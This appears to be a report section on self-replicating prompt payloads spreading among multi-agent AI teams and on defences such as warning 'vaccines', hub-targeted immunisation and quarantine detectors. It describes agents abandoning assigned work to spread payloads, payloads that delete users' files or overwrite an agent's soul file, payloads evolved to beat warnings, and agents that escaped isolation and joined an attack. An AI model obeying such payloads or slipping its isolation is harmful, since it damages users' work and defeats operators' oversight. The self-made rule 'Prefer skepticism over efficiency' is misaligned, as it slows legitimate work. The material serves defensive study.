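The test may also have missed some drawbacks of the active vaccine. It examined one agent's reply at a time, so it couldn't show whether a team wastes time on false alarms. In one of the vaccine's memories, the agent receives an order to evacuate the laboratory because of possible contamination and treats it as suspicious, partly because the message is short and "out of style". An agent with this memory might also question a real evacuation order, but the test included no real emergencies.

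### How ideas spread through messages and files

*Mind Viruses* used newer models and studied payloads that spread by persuasion. In one setting, six agents worked on a coding project for 30 turns each, with shared files and private messages. One agent started with the payload in its system prompt and could only send messages. The payloads promoted ideas such as whale welfare or the supremacy of AI over humans. Another model, Kimi K2.5, created them by repeatedly rewriting the texts that had spread best. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

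Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B were susceptible to the AI supremacy payload, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. In one Gemini run, agents stopped their assigned work and wrote code to spread the message to other files. Harmless ideas spread more easily, including among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, some of which abandoned their project and started designing software to translate whale sounds.

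The other setting was a chain of meetings between two agents. Each agent had ten turns, and infected agents then met new ones, carrying over only their files. Agents with the payload in their "soul" file, which feeds the system prompt, infected 55% of the agents they met. Agents that had saved it elsewhere infected 17%, and when they failed, it was usually because they never mentioned the payload to their partner.

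Ideas often changed as agents retold them. One payload about American dominance turned into a text about the computer hardware that agents depend on. The four payloads that required a specific action changed less because they included an instruction to copy the text exactly. They ranged from one that made agents create a file advertising a cryptocurrency to one that made them delete a user's files. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

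Real networks may be harder to infect. *Mind Viruses* also found roughly 2,000 attempts to start this kind of spread in about 700,000 posts on Moltbook, the social network for agents. A few accounts produced most of the resulting activity, and the paper found no convincing case of a payload that kept passing from agent to agent.

### What a warning changed

The vaccine in *Mind Viruses* is one paragraph at the end of the soul file. It warns the agent that other agents have caught "mind viruses", which are self-spreading thoughts or goals, and asks it to help stop them. It also tells the agent to treat any request to do something and pass it on to the next agent as a mind virus, and to refuse it. A model wrote the paragraph in one attempt, and the researchers did not refine it.

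In the chain of meetings, this warning completely stopped the four action payloads. The description of this test doesn't give the number of meetings, so it is hard to know how close to zero the true infection rate is. The study ran most of its experiments on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded its infected partner to remove the payload from its soul file. This resembles a cure that spreads between agents, except that the warned agent has to argue for it. One cured agent wrote itself several new rules, including "Prefer skepticism over efficiency". Such a rule could slow an agent down long after the payload is gone, and it could spread to other agents.

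The experiments with the warning did not measure false alarms or lost work. Both are likely in a team, because the rule also covers ordinary requests to do something and pass it on, such as when a manager asks an agent to update a file and tell the others to do the same. In the laboratory experiment, a similar warning, the active instruction, reduced the average acceptance of harmless requests from 87% to 61%. That experiment used much older models, but there is no evidence yet that the newer warning disrupts harmless work less.

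Some models may not need a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the action payloads without one, even when a payload was already in its own soul file, and often warned its partner instead. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these payloads as Claude Haiku 4.5, so an operator can't assume that a more capable model will resist.

### Does a vaccine work against unfamiliar payloads?

The laboratory experiment suggests that a vaccine can protect against payloads on other subjects, because the false memories never mentioned explosions. But the memories and most of the attacks both involved an urgent message that demanded something drastic. Only two of the 12 attack messages were short and calm, and the published table doesn't report them separately. A payload that asks for something small and routine might not remind the agent of its vaccine.

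*Mind Viruses* tested the warning against payloads designed to defeat it. Over 15 generations, the researchers evolved more than 150 payloads against warned Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, using a model that could read the failed conversations to rewrite the payloads. None spread beyond the first new agent, and most didn't infect even that one. In a few cases, a warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the payload on. That refusal would stop an outbreak, but if the action were to delete files, the first agent would still lose them.

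The best of the new payloads, which described its instructions as practical advice for agents that lose their memory, infected a warned agent about 5% of the time. An infection with a constant 5% success rate would keep spreading only if each agent met more than 20 others. The search could easily have missed payloads like this because it normally tested each candidate in two steps of three meetings each, and a payload with a 5% success rate would survive both steps only about 2% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against highly infectious payloads but much weaker evidence against those that spread only occasionally.

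Like the payloads the warning describes, all of these asked agents to pass them on. The researchers argue that this is unavoidable, since payloads without a clear request soon stopped spreading in their experiments. That may be true of payloads that work by persuasion, but others spread whether or not the agent agrees to pass them on. In the paired chats with images, for instance, the software sent the adversarial image along with every question about it.

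In another example from the study, ordinary payloads failed to spread on a simulated social network, so the researchers built one that asked agents to run an installation script. The script replaced the agent's soul file with an infected version. This payload infected new Gemini 3 Flash agents about 60% of the time but didn't work on Claude Haiku 4.5. These agents had no warning, but a warning in the soul file might not have lasted anyway, because the script would have deleted it with the rest of the file. Operators could avoid this by putting the warning in a part of the system prompt that agents can't edit, though the agent would still have to recognise the script as a threat before running it.

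### Do vaccinated agents protect the others?

Herd immunity has not been shown for false memories or warnings. Peigné and colleagues gave the same defence to every agent in a run, and *Mind Viruses* did not mix warned and unwarned newcomers. To show herd immunity, an experiment would have to vaccinate different shares of a population and count infections only among the unvaccinated agents. The Cowpox experiments varied the number of defended agents, but those agents released cures that spread, so the results don't show what a vaccine would do.

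Herd immunity is also hard to observe in small teams. In the main version of the coding experiment, the infected agent could message all five colleagues directly. Vaccinating four of them would have stopped those four from repeating the message, but would not have protected the fifth from the infected agent's first message. In another version, the infected agent could reach only one colleague, who was connected to the other four. A perfect vaccine for that colleague would have protected the rest, but the study did not test this.

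For a large population, the coverage formulas give a rough idea of what a vaccine would have to achieve. With an R0 of 21, close to the lowest value in the *AgentWorm* projection, a perfect vaccine has to reach

1 − 1/21 = 95.2%

of agents. In a population of 40,000, that leaves no more than 1,904 unvaccinated. A vaccine that blocks only 90% of infections can't stop the outbreak at any coverage, because each infected agent would still infect 21 × 0.1 = 2.1 others.

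To stop this outbreak, a vaccine would have to block more than 95.2% of infections. If a payload infects 55% of unwarned agents, as it did from the soul file, the vaccine has to reduce that rate to below 2.6%. Even if no vaccinated agent became infected, researchers would need to test about 113 independent meetings to show this with 95% confidence.

The laboratory results fall well short of that level. The active vaccine reduced the share of runs with an explosion from 23% to 10%, a drop of 57%. If infections fell by the same proportion, which the study doesn't show, vaccinating every agent would stop only payloads with an R0 below about 2.3. That would barely cover the values of 1.3 to 2.1 that *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured early in its outbreaks, and it wouldn't cover those in the *AgentWorm* projection.

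### Vaccinating the best-connected agents first

The coverage formulas treat all agents alike, but an operator can do better by vaccinating the agents with the most contacts first. In the earlier network of ten agents around a single hub, perfectly vaccinating the hub removes every route the payload could take between agents, so the spectral radius falls from 3 to 0. Vaccinating any other agent lowers it only to 2.83.

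Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, worked out how this affects large networks. An agent with many links is more likely to catch an infection and can then pass it to more agents, so its importance grows with the square of its number of links. Let k be an agent's degree, ⟨k⟩ the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ the average of the squared degrees. If operators choose agents at random, the share they have to vaccinate is

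v = 1 − (γ/β) × ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

Suppose β/γ is 0.25 in a population of 100 agents. Ninety agents have two links each, and ten hubs have 20 each. The average degree is 3.8 and the average squared degree is 43.6, so operators who choose agents at random have to vaccinate about 65% of them to stop the infection. If every agent had about 3.8 links instead, it would die out without any vaccine.

Vaccinating hubs first takes far fewer doses than vaccinating agents at random. The squared degrees of the 100 agents add up to 4,360, and the hubs account for 4,000 of that. Giving eight hubs a perfect vaccine reduces the total to 1,160. Each infected agent then infects roughly 0.25 × 1,160/380 = 0.76 others, where 380 is the sum of all the agents' degrees. Eight doses given to hubs are therefore about as effective as 65 given at random.

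The difference grows with the size of the network if its largest hubs grow too. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied scale-free networks, in which most members have few links but a small number have very many. As these networks grow, ⟨k²⟩ keeps rising and the share of members that must be vaccinated at random approaches 100%. They simulated networks of 10,000 to one million members with an average of six links and β/γ = 0.25. When links were spread fairly evenly, random vaccination worked at about 38.5% coverage. In a scale-free network with a million members, their approximate formula implies that random vaccination would need about 81% coverage. Starting with the best-connected members reduced the required coverage to about 16%.

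Operators don't have to identify every hub correctly. *Halting viruses in scale-free networks* found that even a weak preference for hubs makes it possible to eradicate some infections. The paper studied curing infected members rather than vaccinating them, so its result also supports cleaning well-connected agents first.

### Finding hubs without a map

A company can find the hubs among its own agents from its message logs, but on an open network, nobody may have a complete record of who talks to whom. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed acquaintance immunisation for this situation in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*. The operator picks an agent at random, asks it to name a random contact, and vaccinates that contact instead.

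This works because well-connected agents are on more contact lists. In the example with 100 agents, a randomly chosen agent is a hub 10% of the time. But the hubs hold 200 of the 380 link ends, so if links are otherwise random, a randomly named contact is a hub about 53% of the time. By the formula above, roughly 17 doses would be enough on average, compared with about 65 for random vaccination and eight for vaccinating known hubs.

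Cohen and colleagues calculated that in many scale-free networks the method lowers the required coverage from nearly 100% to about 25%. At that level, vaccination breaks the network into small separate groups, so even an infection that always spreads on contact can't cause a large outbreak. The 16% for targeted vaccination isn't directly comparable because it applied to an infection of moderate strength. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) gives a similar 20% to 25% and confirms that the method needs more doses than targeting known hubs.

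The method works because some agents have more contacts than others. It still helps when the differences are fairly small, but if every agent has the same number of links, a named contact is no better connected than anyone else. The method also requires honest answers, and an infected agent might name a contact that hardly matters. Cohen and colleagues suggest making the process less predictable by sometimes skipping a named contact or vaccinating a randomly chosen agent directly. With AI agents, an operator could instead take the contact from the selected agent's message log.

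Operators who can see a little more of the network have other simple methods. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), following a random path from contact to contact to choose whom to vaccinate works as well as asking for acquaintances. If some links are busier than others, choosing a contact on a busy link works better than choosing one at random. For agents, this could mean vaccinating the colleague that the selected agent exchanges the most messages with.

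These calculations assume a perfect vaccine. An imperfect one is least reliable for hubs because they meet the payload so often. If a payload infects an unvaccinated agent in half of all contacts with infected agents, and a vaccine blocks 90% of those infections, a vaccinated agent has a 5% chance of infection per contact. After 20 contacts, it has a 64% chance of having been infected at least once. Hubs may therefore need a defence such as a sandbox, which is stronger than a warning.

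Which agents to vaccinate also depends on what each agent is allowed to do. In the simulated laboratory, Atlas could spread an instruction with a manager's authority, while Deng operated the robot that could cause the explosion. Vaccinating Atlas might limit the spread more than vaccinating Deng, but do less to prevent the damage. If the vaccine makes agents less cooperative, it would also disrupt work most when given to a manager whose colleagues all depend on its replies.

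## Isolating infected agents in working teams

No vaccine works every time, so a team also needs a way to deal with agents that become infected. Operators can cut these agents off, replace them or correct their messages, but they have to find them first. If they mistake a healthy agent for an infected one, they interrupt its work.

### Separating attackers from the agents they convert

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed *G-Safeguard*, an early method for isolating infected agents. After each round of conversation, G-Safeguard converts every agent's messages into numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network, a program that learns from the members of a network and the links between them, combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours to classify the agent as attacked or healthy. G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so the agent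 can still read messages but can't send any. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a related method that cuts links in both directions and is meant for unknown attacks.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *INFA-GUARD* that two classes of agent are too few. Some agents are attackers from the start, because someone has altered their instructions, memory or tools. Others begin with a correct answer and switch to the attackers' answer after talking to them. *INFA-GUARD* calls only this second group infected, but attackers also act on the payload and pass it on, so "converted agents" is a clearer name for the second group.

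Converted agents can keep an outbreak going after the attackers have gone. Zhou and colleagues compared two defences, one that dealt only with attackers and one that also dealt with converted agents. After three rounds, the share of agents behaving harmfully was higher under the attacker-only defence, by 11% in attacks through memory and 30% in attacks through tools.

In most of these experiments, attackers argue for a wrong answer, and the agents they persuade repeat it. These agents are not instructed to copy any text word for word, so the results may not apply to self-replicating prompts.

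### How INFA-Guard detects and treats each group

INFA-Guard also uses a graph neural network, but it tracks how each agent's messages change, using the latest message, its difference from the previous one and the average of all messages so far. It separately estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it has been converted.

The communication graph provides a further clue. A converted agent must have received the false claim from a neighbour, which is either an attacker or another converted agent, and so on back to an attacker. During training, INFA-Guard therefore penalises the network for flagging a converted agent whose neighbours all look healthy. If p is the agent's estimated probability of being converted, and a and b are the highest probabilities among its neighbours of being an attacker and of being converted, the penalty is

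p(1 − a)²(1 − b)².

With p = 0.8 and a and b both at 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbour is almost certainly an attacker, with a = 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.006.

INFA-Guard applies similar reasoning when it runs. When it flags an agent as converted but none of that agent's neighbours, it clears the agent if the agent is more than two links from any known attacker and its probability of being converted isn't rising noticeably. Otherwise it keeps the flag and also flags the most suspicious neighbour. Zhou and colleagues prove that the chain back to an attacker always exists, but only if claims travel along known links and no agent switches to a wrong answer by itself. Language models sometimes make such mistakes, and INFA-Guard could then flag a healthy neighbour.

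INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that seems least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. Agents that attackers have converted stay in the team, but GPT-4o rewrites their replies to remove harmful or misleading content. Correct messages from other agents are then supposed to bring the converted agents back to the right answer. Unlike Foresight-Guided Local Purification, INFA-Guard doesn't search a converted agent's memory for the payload, so a payload stored there could return.

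### What the tests measured

In the main tests, teams of agents talked for three rounds over randomly drawn networks. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-235B, both well behind current models. In three kinds of attack, attackers argued for wrong answers to questions about common sense, exam subjects or school maths. The tool attacks used malicious instructions like those an agent might receive from an outside program, and the memory attacks planted false information in the attackers' memories.

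The first figure in each table cell is the share of agents that gave a wrong or harmful response after three rounds. The second is the share of tasks in which the majority of the team answered correctly or, for tool attacks, resisted the attack.

| Attack | GPT-4o mini, no defence | GPT-4o mini, G-Safeguard | GPT-4o mini, INFA-Guard | Qwen3, no defence | Qwen3, G-Safeguard | Qwen3, INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
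| Common sense | 59% / 42% | 32% / 68% | 23% / 77% | 79% / 17% | 26% / 78% | 13% / 87% |
| Exam subjects | 41% / 60% | 18% / 82% | 15% / 85% | 58% / 38% | 23% / 78% | 20% / 82% |
| School maths | 18% / 82% | 7% / 93% | 7% / 93% | 11% / 90% | 3% / 97% | 3% / 97% |
| Tools | 68% / 33% | 13% / 89% | 2% / 98% | 14% / 87% | 7% / 93% | 4% / 98% |
| Memory | 38% / 63% | 18% / 83% | 6% / 97% | 44% / 53% | 13% / 88% | 9% / 92% |

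INFA-Guard reduced the first figure by an average of 33 percentage points and beat G-Safeguard in eight of the ten settings, with ties in school maths. AgentSafe, which controls what information agents may share, did better against tool attacks on Qwen3, limiting them to 0.3%, although Zhou and colleagues say INFA-Guard was the best defence everywhere. Some of the differences are small. Most of the team results are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks per setting, so the gap between 82% and 85% on exam questions would be two tasks.

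Part of INFA-Guard's advantage may come from the model that does the repairs. INFA-Guard uses GPT-4o to rewrite replies, with instructions that include giving the correct answer. GPT-4o is stronger than the GPT-4o mini agents it corrects, and G-Safeguard has no such help. A fairer comparison would use a repair model no better than the agents, or instruct GPT-4o to remove the harmful content without answering the question.

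Agents get some answers wrong even without attackers' influence. In Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o mini in random networks, 29% of agents answered common-sense questions incorrectly before reading any messages. After three rounds, this share rose to 54% without a defence but stayed at 29% with G-Safeguard. The defence therefore prevented nearly all of the spread, even though the final error rate looks high.

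### New networks, larger teams and independent tests

Both defences work on networks and team sizes other than those used for training. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on conversations among eight GPT-4o mini agents and then used it with up to 80 agents. In a team of 65, the share of agents behaving harmfully after three rounds fell from 51% to 12%. INFA-Guard reduced this share from 21% to 9% in teams of 20 and from 17% to 9% in teams of 50. INFA-Guard also outperformed the other defences on average in chain, tree and star networks.

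G-Safeguard transferred less reliably to other models. With DeepSeek-V3 in random networks, it reduced wrong answers on exam questions from 46% to 5%. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku agents faced tool attacks, in all four network shapes more of them behaved harmfully with the defence than without it. In the chain, for example, the share rose from 21% to 29%. This may be because removing links also blocks messages that would have corrected an agent's mistake.

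INFA-Guard is trained on artificial conversations in which every attacker and converted agent is labeled. Zhou and colleagues don't report testing it on a whole type of attack left out of the training data, which would be a harder test.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, compared both defences with their own and found both less effective than their developers had reported. The next table shows each group's figures for the share of GPT-4o mini agents that behaved harmfully under tool attacks in random networks.

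| Tested by | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26.2% | 3.3% | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | – |
| Yan and colleagues | 48.3% | 25.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |

G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard each did best in the tests run by their own developers. The results without any defence show that the set-ups differed, so the conflicting rankings don't prove that any of the figures are wrong. Yan and colleagues also appear to have let the teams finish three rounds before applying each defence, whereas INFA-Guard normally acts in every round. INFA-Guard's weaker result in their tests may therefore be due to acting late.

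### Running costs

INFA-Guard adds only 7.2% to the amount of text that language models read and 9.3% to the amount they write, all of it from the repair model. G-Safeguard adds nothing, because its detector isn't a language model. Inspector, in which a separate agent reviews and corrects messages, adds 227% and 75%. These percentages count all text equally, although GPT-4o costs more to use than GPT-4o mini. They also exclude the computation needed to run the graph neural networks and the work of producing labelled conversations to train them.

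### When the detector isolates healthy agents

As with Foresight-Guided Local Purification, most flags are wrong when infections are rare, but here each false alarm isolates a healthy agent. Suppose 2 of 100 agents are infected, and the detector finds 95% of infected agents but wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. On average, it isolates 1.9 infected agents and 4.9 of the 98 healthy ones, so only 28% of its flags are right. For at least half to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be below 2%.

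False positives add up if the detector runs after every round and quarantine is permanent. If the checks are independent, a healthy agent has a 40% chance of losing its links within ten rounds. Real errors are probably less independent, since an agent with an unusual writing style may trigger the detector repeatedly while others never do.

This problem can be easy to miss in published accuracy figures. When Wang and colleagues gave agents different roles, G-Safeguard identified attackers with over 80% accuracy. If the detector in the example were 80% accurate on both infected and healthy agents, it would isolate about 20 healthy agents while catching one or two infected ones.

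Isolating agents does more harm to a team of specialists than to a team that votes on answers, which can lose five of its 100 members without much harm. If five agents each do one step of a job and each has a 5% chance of a false quarantine in a given round, at least one step is missing in 23% of rounds. In the simulated chemistry laboratory used to test vaccines, only one agent could operate the robot, so isolating it would stop every experiment. In a star-shaped network, isolating the hub disconnects all the other agents from one another.

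INFA-Guard's replacement method keeps the network's links intact but can still leave a team without a specialist it needs. If it replaced the agent that operates the laboratory's robot with a copy of the agent that reviews literature, the team would have two reviewers and no robot operator. This made little difference in the published tests because the agents were all answering the same question. Whoever runs a team of specialists would need a trusted backup of each agent.

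Repairing an agent preserves more of its work than removing the agent. PropGuard traces harmful content to its source, corrects the message, memory or tool result responsible, and reruns the steps that depended on it. When Yan and colleagues removed links instead of making these repairs, the share of agents behaving harmfully rose by only three to four percentage points. But team success dropped from 83% to 77% for common-sense questions, from 97% to 87% for tool attacks and from 93% to 85% for memory attacks. Much of the damage from isolation therefore came from the loss of useful messages.

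However, a false alarm leads the repair model to rewrite a correct message, and other agents may not notice the change. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that attackers could trigger excessive repairs, and that a faulty rule shared by all agents could damage legitimate content throughout the system. It recommends auditing the changes, since a count of completed repairs doesn't show how many were necessary. Quarantine at least leaves the agent's original work unchanged, so an operator can restore it after a false alarm.

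### Acting before the payload moves on

Quarantine can't undo infections that an agent has already caused. If R0 is 3, it has to prevent more than two thirds of the infections each agent would otherwise cause, or the outbreak continues. If an infected agent has c contacts per round and operators isolate it after D rounds, it infects

cβD

others on average. With three contacts and β = 0.2, each infected agent causes 0.6 infections per round, so quarantine has to take effect within an average of 1.67 rounds.

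A detector that runs at the end of each round and finds 95% of infected agents takes 1.05 rounds on average to find each one, which reduces new infections per infected agent to 0.63. If it finds only half of them, it takes two rounds on average and each infected agent infects 1.2 others, so the infection keeps spreading. With β = 0.8, an infected agent infects 2.4 others in its first round, so even a perfect detector that runs only at the end of the round would act too late.

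In Wang and colleagues' tests, this happened quickly in a team of 65 agents. Without a defence, the share of agents behaving harmfully rose from 10% to 33% in the first round and reached 51% after the third. With G-Safeguard, the share was only 8% after the first round, so the detector evidently acted on the answers agents gave before reading each other's messages.

These attackers could be detected this early because they argued for false answers from the start. An agent that only carries a payload sends messages with nothing unusual for a detector to find. PropGuard also examines agents' memories, incoming messages and tool results. Without this information, the share of agents behaving harmfully rose from 7% to 23% in tool attacks and from 8% to 26% in memory attacks.

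Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that INFA-Guard needs at least one round of conversation before it can identify a threat, and Wang and colleagues say that some agents are already compromised when G-Safeguard finds an attacker. Checking each message before delivery would avoid this delay, but every message would have to wait for the check. Checking before delivery may still be the only useful option against a payload that does its damage the first time an agent reads it.

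### When the real network differs from the designed one

Quarantine works only if removing an agent's links stops it from communicating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026, in which the agents were supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within about five days, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models also got around controls designed to isolate them from the internet.

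As designed, these agents had no links to each other, so the spectral radius of their network was zero and no infection could have spread. If every agent had read every other agent's messages, each would have had 1,199 neighbours, and an infection could have persisted with β/γ as low as about 0.001. The real network was somewhere between these extremes, but calculations based on the design would have included none of its links.

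The incident shows that agents can form a large network that their operator never designed, but it doesn't prove that they infected one another. Wu and colleagues, who studied harmful tasks handed from one agent to another, point out that shared instructions or independent discovery could also explain how so many agents came to use the same channel. They add that shared files or accounts can connect even agents that never run at the same time, so a payload may remain there after the agent that left it is quarantined.

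Infection can also spread by routes other than messages between agents. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies five boundaries where isolation can fail: those between an agent and other agents, its users, its tools, the actions it carries out and the outside environment. G-Safeguard removes only the links between agents, so a quarantined agent that can still write to a shared folder needs a further restriction, such as a sandbox.

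Unknown links also weaken detection. If a payload reaches an agent through a hidden channel, all the agent's known neighbours may be healthy. INFA-Guard's rule, which reduces errors when the map of the network is complete, would then either clear the infected agent as a false alarm or flag a healthy neighbour as well.

Operators can test isolation by placing a harmless marker in one agent's environment and checking whether another agent's tools can read it, as Wu and colleagues did. Such tests can reveal a link, but only along routes the operator thinks to check.

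## When a network can be accurate and still resist spreading errors

Quarantine removes links after an agent becomes infected. A team could also start with fewer links, but its agents need some to correct each other's honest mistakes. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) ask whether a network can have enough links to give accurate answers but few enough to stop a false claim from spreading. In their model, this is impossible for some teams.

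### Four states and the invasion factor

In this model, a single false claim spreads between agents, and each agent is in one of four states. A susceptible agent could still accept the claim. An exposed agent has received it but isn't passing it on. An infectious agent has accepted it and repeats it to its neighbours. A corrected agent has rejected it but can later become susceptible again.

The invasion factor shows whether the claim can spread from a small start. It is the largest eigenvalue of a table with a row and a column for every agent, where each entry is the average number of times the column's agent would infect the row's agent. Early infections die out if the factor is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1. Operators can lower the entries by having agents verify claims before accepting them, stopping false claims before agents send them on, or correcting infectious agents sooner.

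If all agents are alike, the invasion factor simplifies to

sτλ,

where s is an agent's susceptibility, τ is the exposure per link and λ is the spectral radius. The exposure depends on how often an infectious agent repeats the claim to a neighbour and for how long. The product sτ plays the same role as β/γ in the spectral threshold, so the claim dies out if λ is below 1/(sτ).

### How many neighbours an agent needs

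The accuracy requirement applies when no false claim is circulating. Each agent forms its own opinion, which is correct with probability p, and then takes a majority vote over this opinion and those of its neighbours. If all opinions are independent and p is above 50%, more votes make the majority more reliable. The minimum useful degree, k*, is the smallest number of neighbours an agent needs to meet the accuracy target.

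Niu and colleagues work through an example with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time and have to reach 90%. Three votes are right with probability

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 71.8%.

The same calculation gives 88.7% for 15 votes and 90.1% for 17. One of the 17 votes is the agent's own, so k* = 16. Fifteen neighbours would be no better than 14, because they would bring the total to 16 votes, which can tie, and if a coin toss decides ties, the 16th vote doesn't improve accuracy. For the same reason, k* is always even under this voting rule.

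### Why some teams have no suitable network

The proof that accuracy and containment can conflict takes four steps.

1. Every agent needs at least k* links to reach the accuracy target, so the average degree is at least k*.
2. The spectral radius is never smaller than the average degree. For a network with two-way links, λ is the largest value that xᵀAx/xᵀx can take, where A is the adjacency matrix and x is any list of numbers that aren't all zero. If x is a list of ones, the fraction equals the average degree.
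3. Every network that meets the target therefore has an invasion factor of at least sτk*. If sτk* is 1 or more, none of them can keep the claim from spreading.
4. If sτk* is below 1, a regular network, in which every agent has exactly k* links, meets both requirements. As with the earlier ring of ten agents, its spectral radius equals its degree, so λ = k* and the invasion factor is sτk*.

No network that meets the target has a lower invasion factor than this regular one. If any agent has more than k* links while the others have at least k*, the average degree exceeds k*, and so does λ. Since k* is even, the operator can build a suitable regular network for any team of more than k* agents by arranging them in a circle and linking each one to the nearest k*/2 on either side.

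In the example, the exposure per link is 0.12. The network can meet both requirements only if s × 0.12 × 16 is below 1, so susceptibility (s) has to stay below about 0.52. The table extends the example to other regular networks of 32 agents.

| Neighbours per agent | Accuracy without a false claim | Susceptibility at which the claim can start to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.8% | Never |
| 8 | 82.8% | Never |
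| 12 | 87.1% | 0.69 |
| 16 | 90.1% | 0.52 |
| 20 | 92.3% | 0.42 |
| 31 (complete network) | 95.8% | 0.27 |

If susceptibility is 0.4, regular networks with 16 to 20 neighbours per agent meet both requirements. At 0.6, the claim spreads on any regular network with more than 13 neighbours per agent, and the team can reach at most about 87% accuracy while containing it.

With 16 neighbours and a susceptibility of s = 0.5, the invasion factor is 0.96, and the earlier formula for outbreak size gives an average of 25 infections in a large population. Keeping the average at two requires lowering s to about 0.26.

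The result also depends heavily on how accurate each agent is. If each agent is right 75% of the time, six neighbours are enough to reach the 90% target, and the conflict disappears at this level of exposure. If each is right 60% of the time, even a vote by all 32 agents reaches only 87%, so no network would meet the target, whether or not false claims spread.

### A fixed message budget

So far, each extra link has given an infectious agent more exposure to hand out. This fits a group chat in which every member reads every message. Niu and colleagues also consider a fixed sender budget, where an agent with more neighbours sends less to each of them. If the total exposure is b and an agent divides it equally among k neighbours, each link carries b/k. On a regular network, λ = k, so the invasion factor is

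s × (b/k) × k = sb.

The number of links cancels out, so if the budget in the example is 1.92 (16 × 0.12), the claim can start to spread at a susceptibility of 0.52 on every regular network, from the ring to the complete network.

In *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*, Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009) derived an earlier version of this result that also covers irregular networks. When each infected member contacts one neighbour at a time, an infection can persist only if its transmission rate exceeds its recovery rate, regardless of the network's structure. When infected members contact all their neighbours, the threshold depends on the spectral radius.

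Between these extremes, a denser network still carries some of the extra risk. Suppose an infected agent sends five messages, each to a randomly chosen neighbour, and repeat messages to the same neighbour have no further effect. By the formula Gómez and colleagues use, the agent reaches an average of 1.9 different agents if it has two neighbours and 4.4 if it has 16.

Many agent systems do have such a limit, although it may apply to reading instead of sending. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) points out that an agent processes only a few of the others' messages because of the size of its context window, the cost of text and the way the software selects messages. If each agent reads a fixed number of messages, it reads each neighbour less often as its number of neighbours grows, and the threshold again stops depending on the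 number of links.

However, such a limit also affects accuracy, because an agent needs 16 opinions besides its own to take a vote of 17. If every agent can send only four messages, agents receive four on average no matter how many links they have, so extra links don't make the vote more reliable. A fixed limit allows both accuracy and resistance to spreading errors only if it is high enough for the vote and agents don't exceed it when they repeat a false claim.

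Outbreaks can reach very different sizes in networks with the same threshold. For example, when corrected agents stay immune and sb = 1.5, an outbreak on a ring reaches seven agents on average, however large the ring is, while one that takes hold in a large complete network reaches about 58% of agents. On the ring, the claim crosses each link with a probability of 0.75, and an agent that caught it from one neighbour can infect only the other, so the outbreak fades. In the complete network, nearly every contact is still susceptible at first. The invasion factor is 1.5 in both cases, but on the ring it includes transmission back to the agent that passed on the claim.

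### Simulated outbreaks and a test with Grok 4.3

Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulated outbreaks on finite networks, and the results matched the direction of their predictions. The simulations followed the model's rules and involved no language models. They support using the equations for small networks, where chance matters, but can't show whether real agents follow those rules.

A separate experiment used six copies of Grok 4.3. AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes it as a reasoning model that is good at following instructions. The copies had no memory and answered 36 two-choice questions about fictional situations. Each copy had a private source with a stated reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90. The software planted a false answer in one copy, which passed it to its neighbours with a stated reliability of 0.80.

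The six agents formed a ring, a network with four links per agent, or a complete network. Across the questions, the researchers varied which agent started with the false answer and which source each agent had. They measured first-generation infections for all 36 questions, and for 12 of them they also let the false answer spread until it stopped.

| Links per agent | Average first-generation infections | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted the false answer | Share of the other five agents ever infected |
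|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

More links led to more infections because the false answer reached more agents, while the chance that an exposed agent adopted it stayed the same. Going from two links to five increased first-generation infections for 24 questions and reduced them for none. An earlier study, *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), also found that denser networks spread planted errors more.

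In all 420 decisions in the Grok test, the agents trusted whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Those with private sources rated 0.74 or 0.78 adopted the false answer, those at 0.80 said they were unsure, and the rest kept the correct answer. Two of the six reliability levels therefore led to infection. Because the design gave every position each level equally often, the expected number of first-generation infections was the number of links divided by three.

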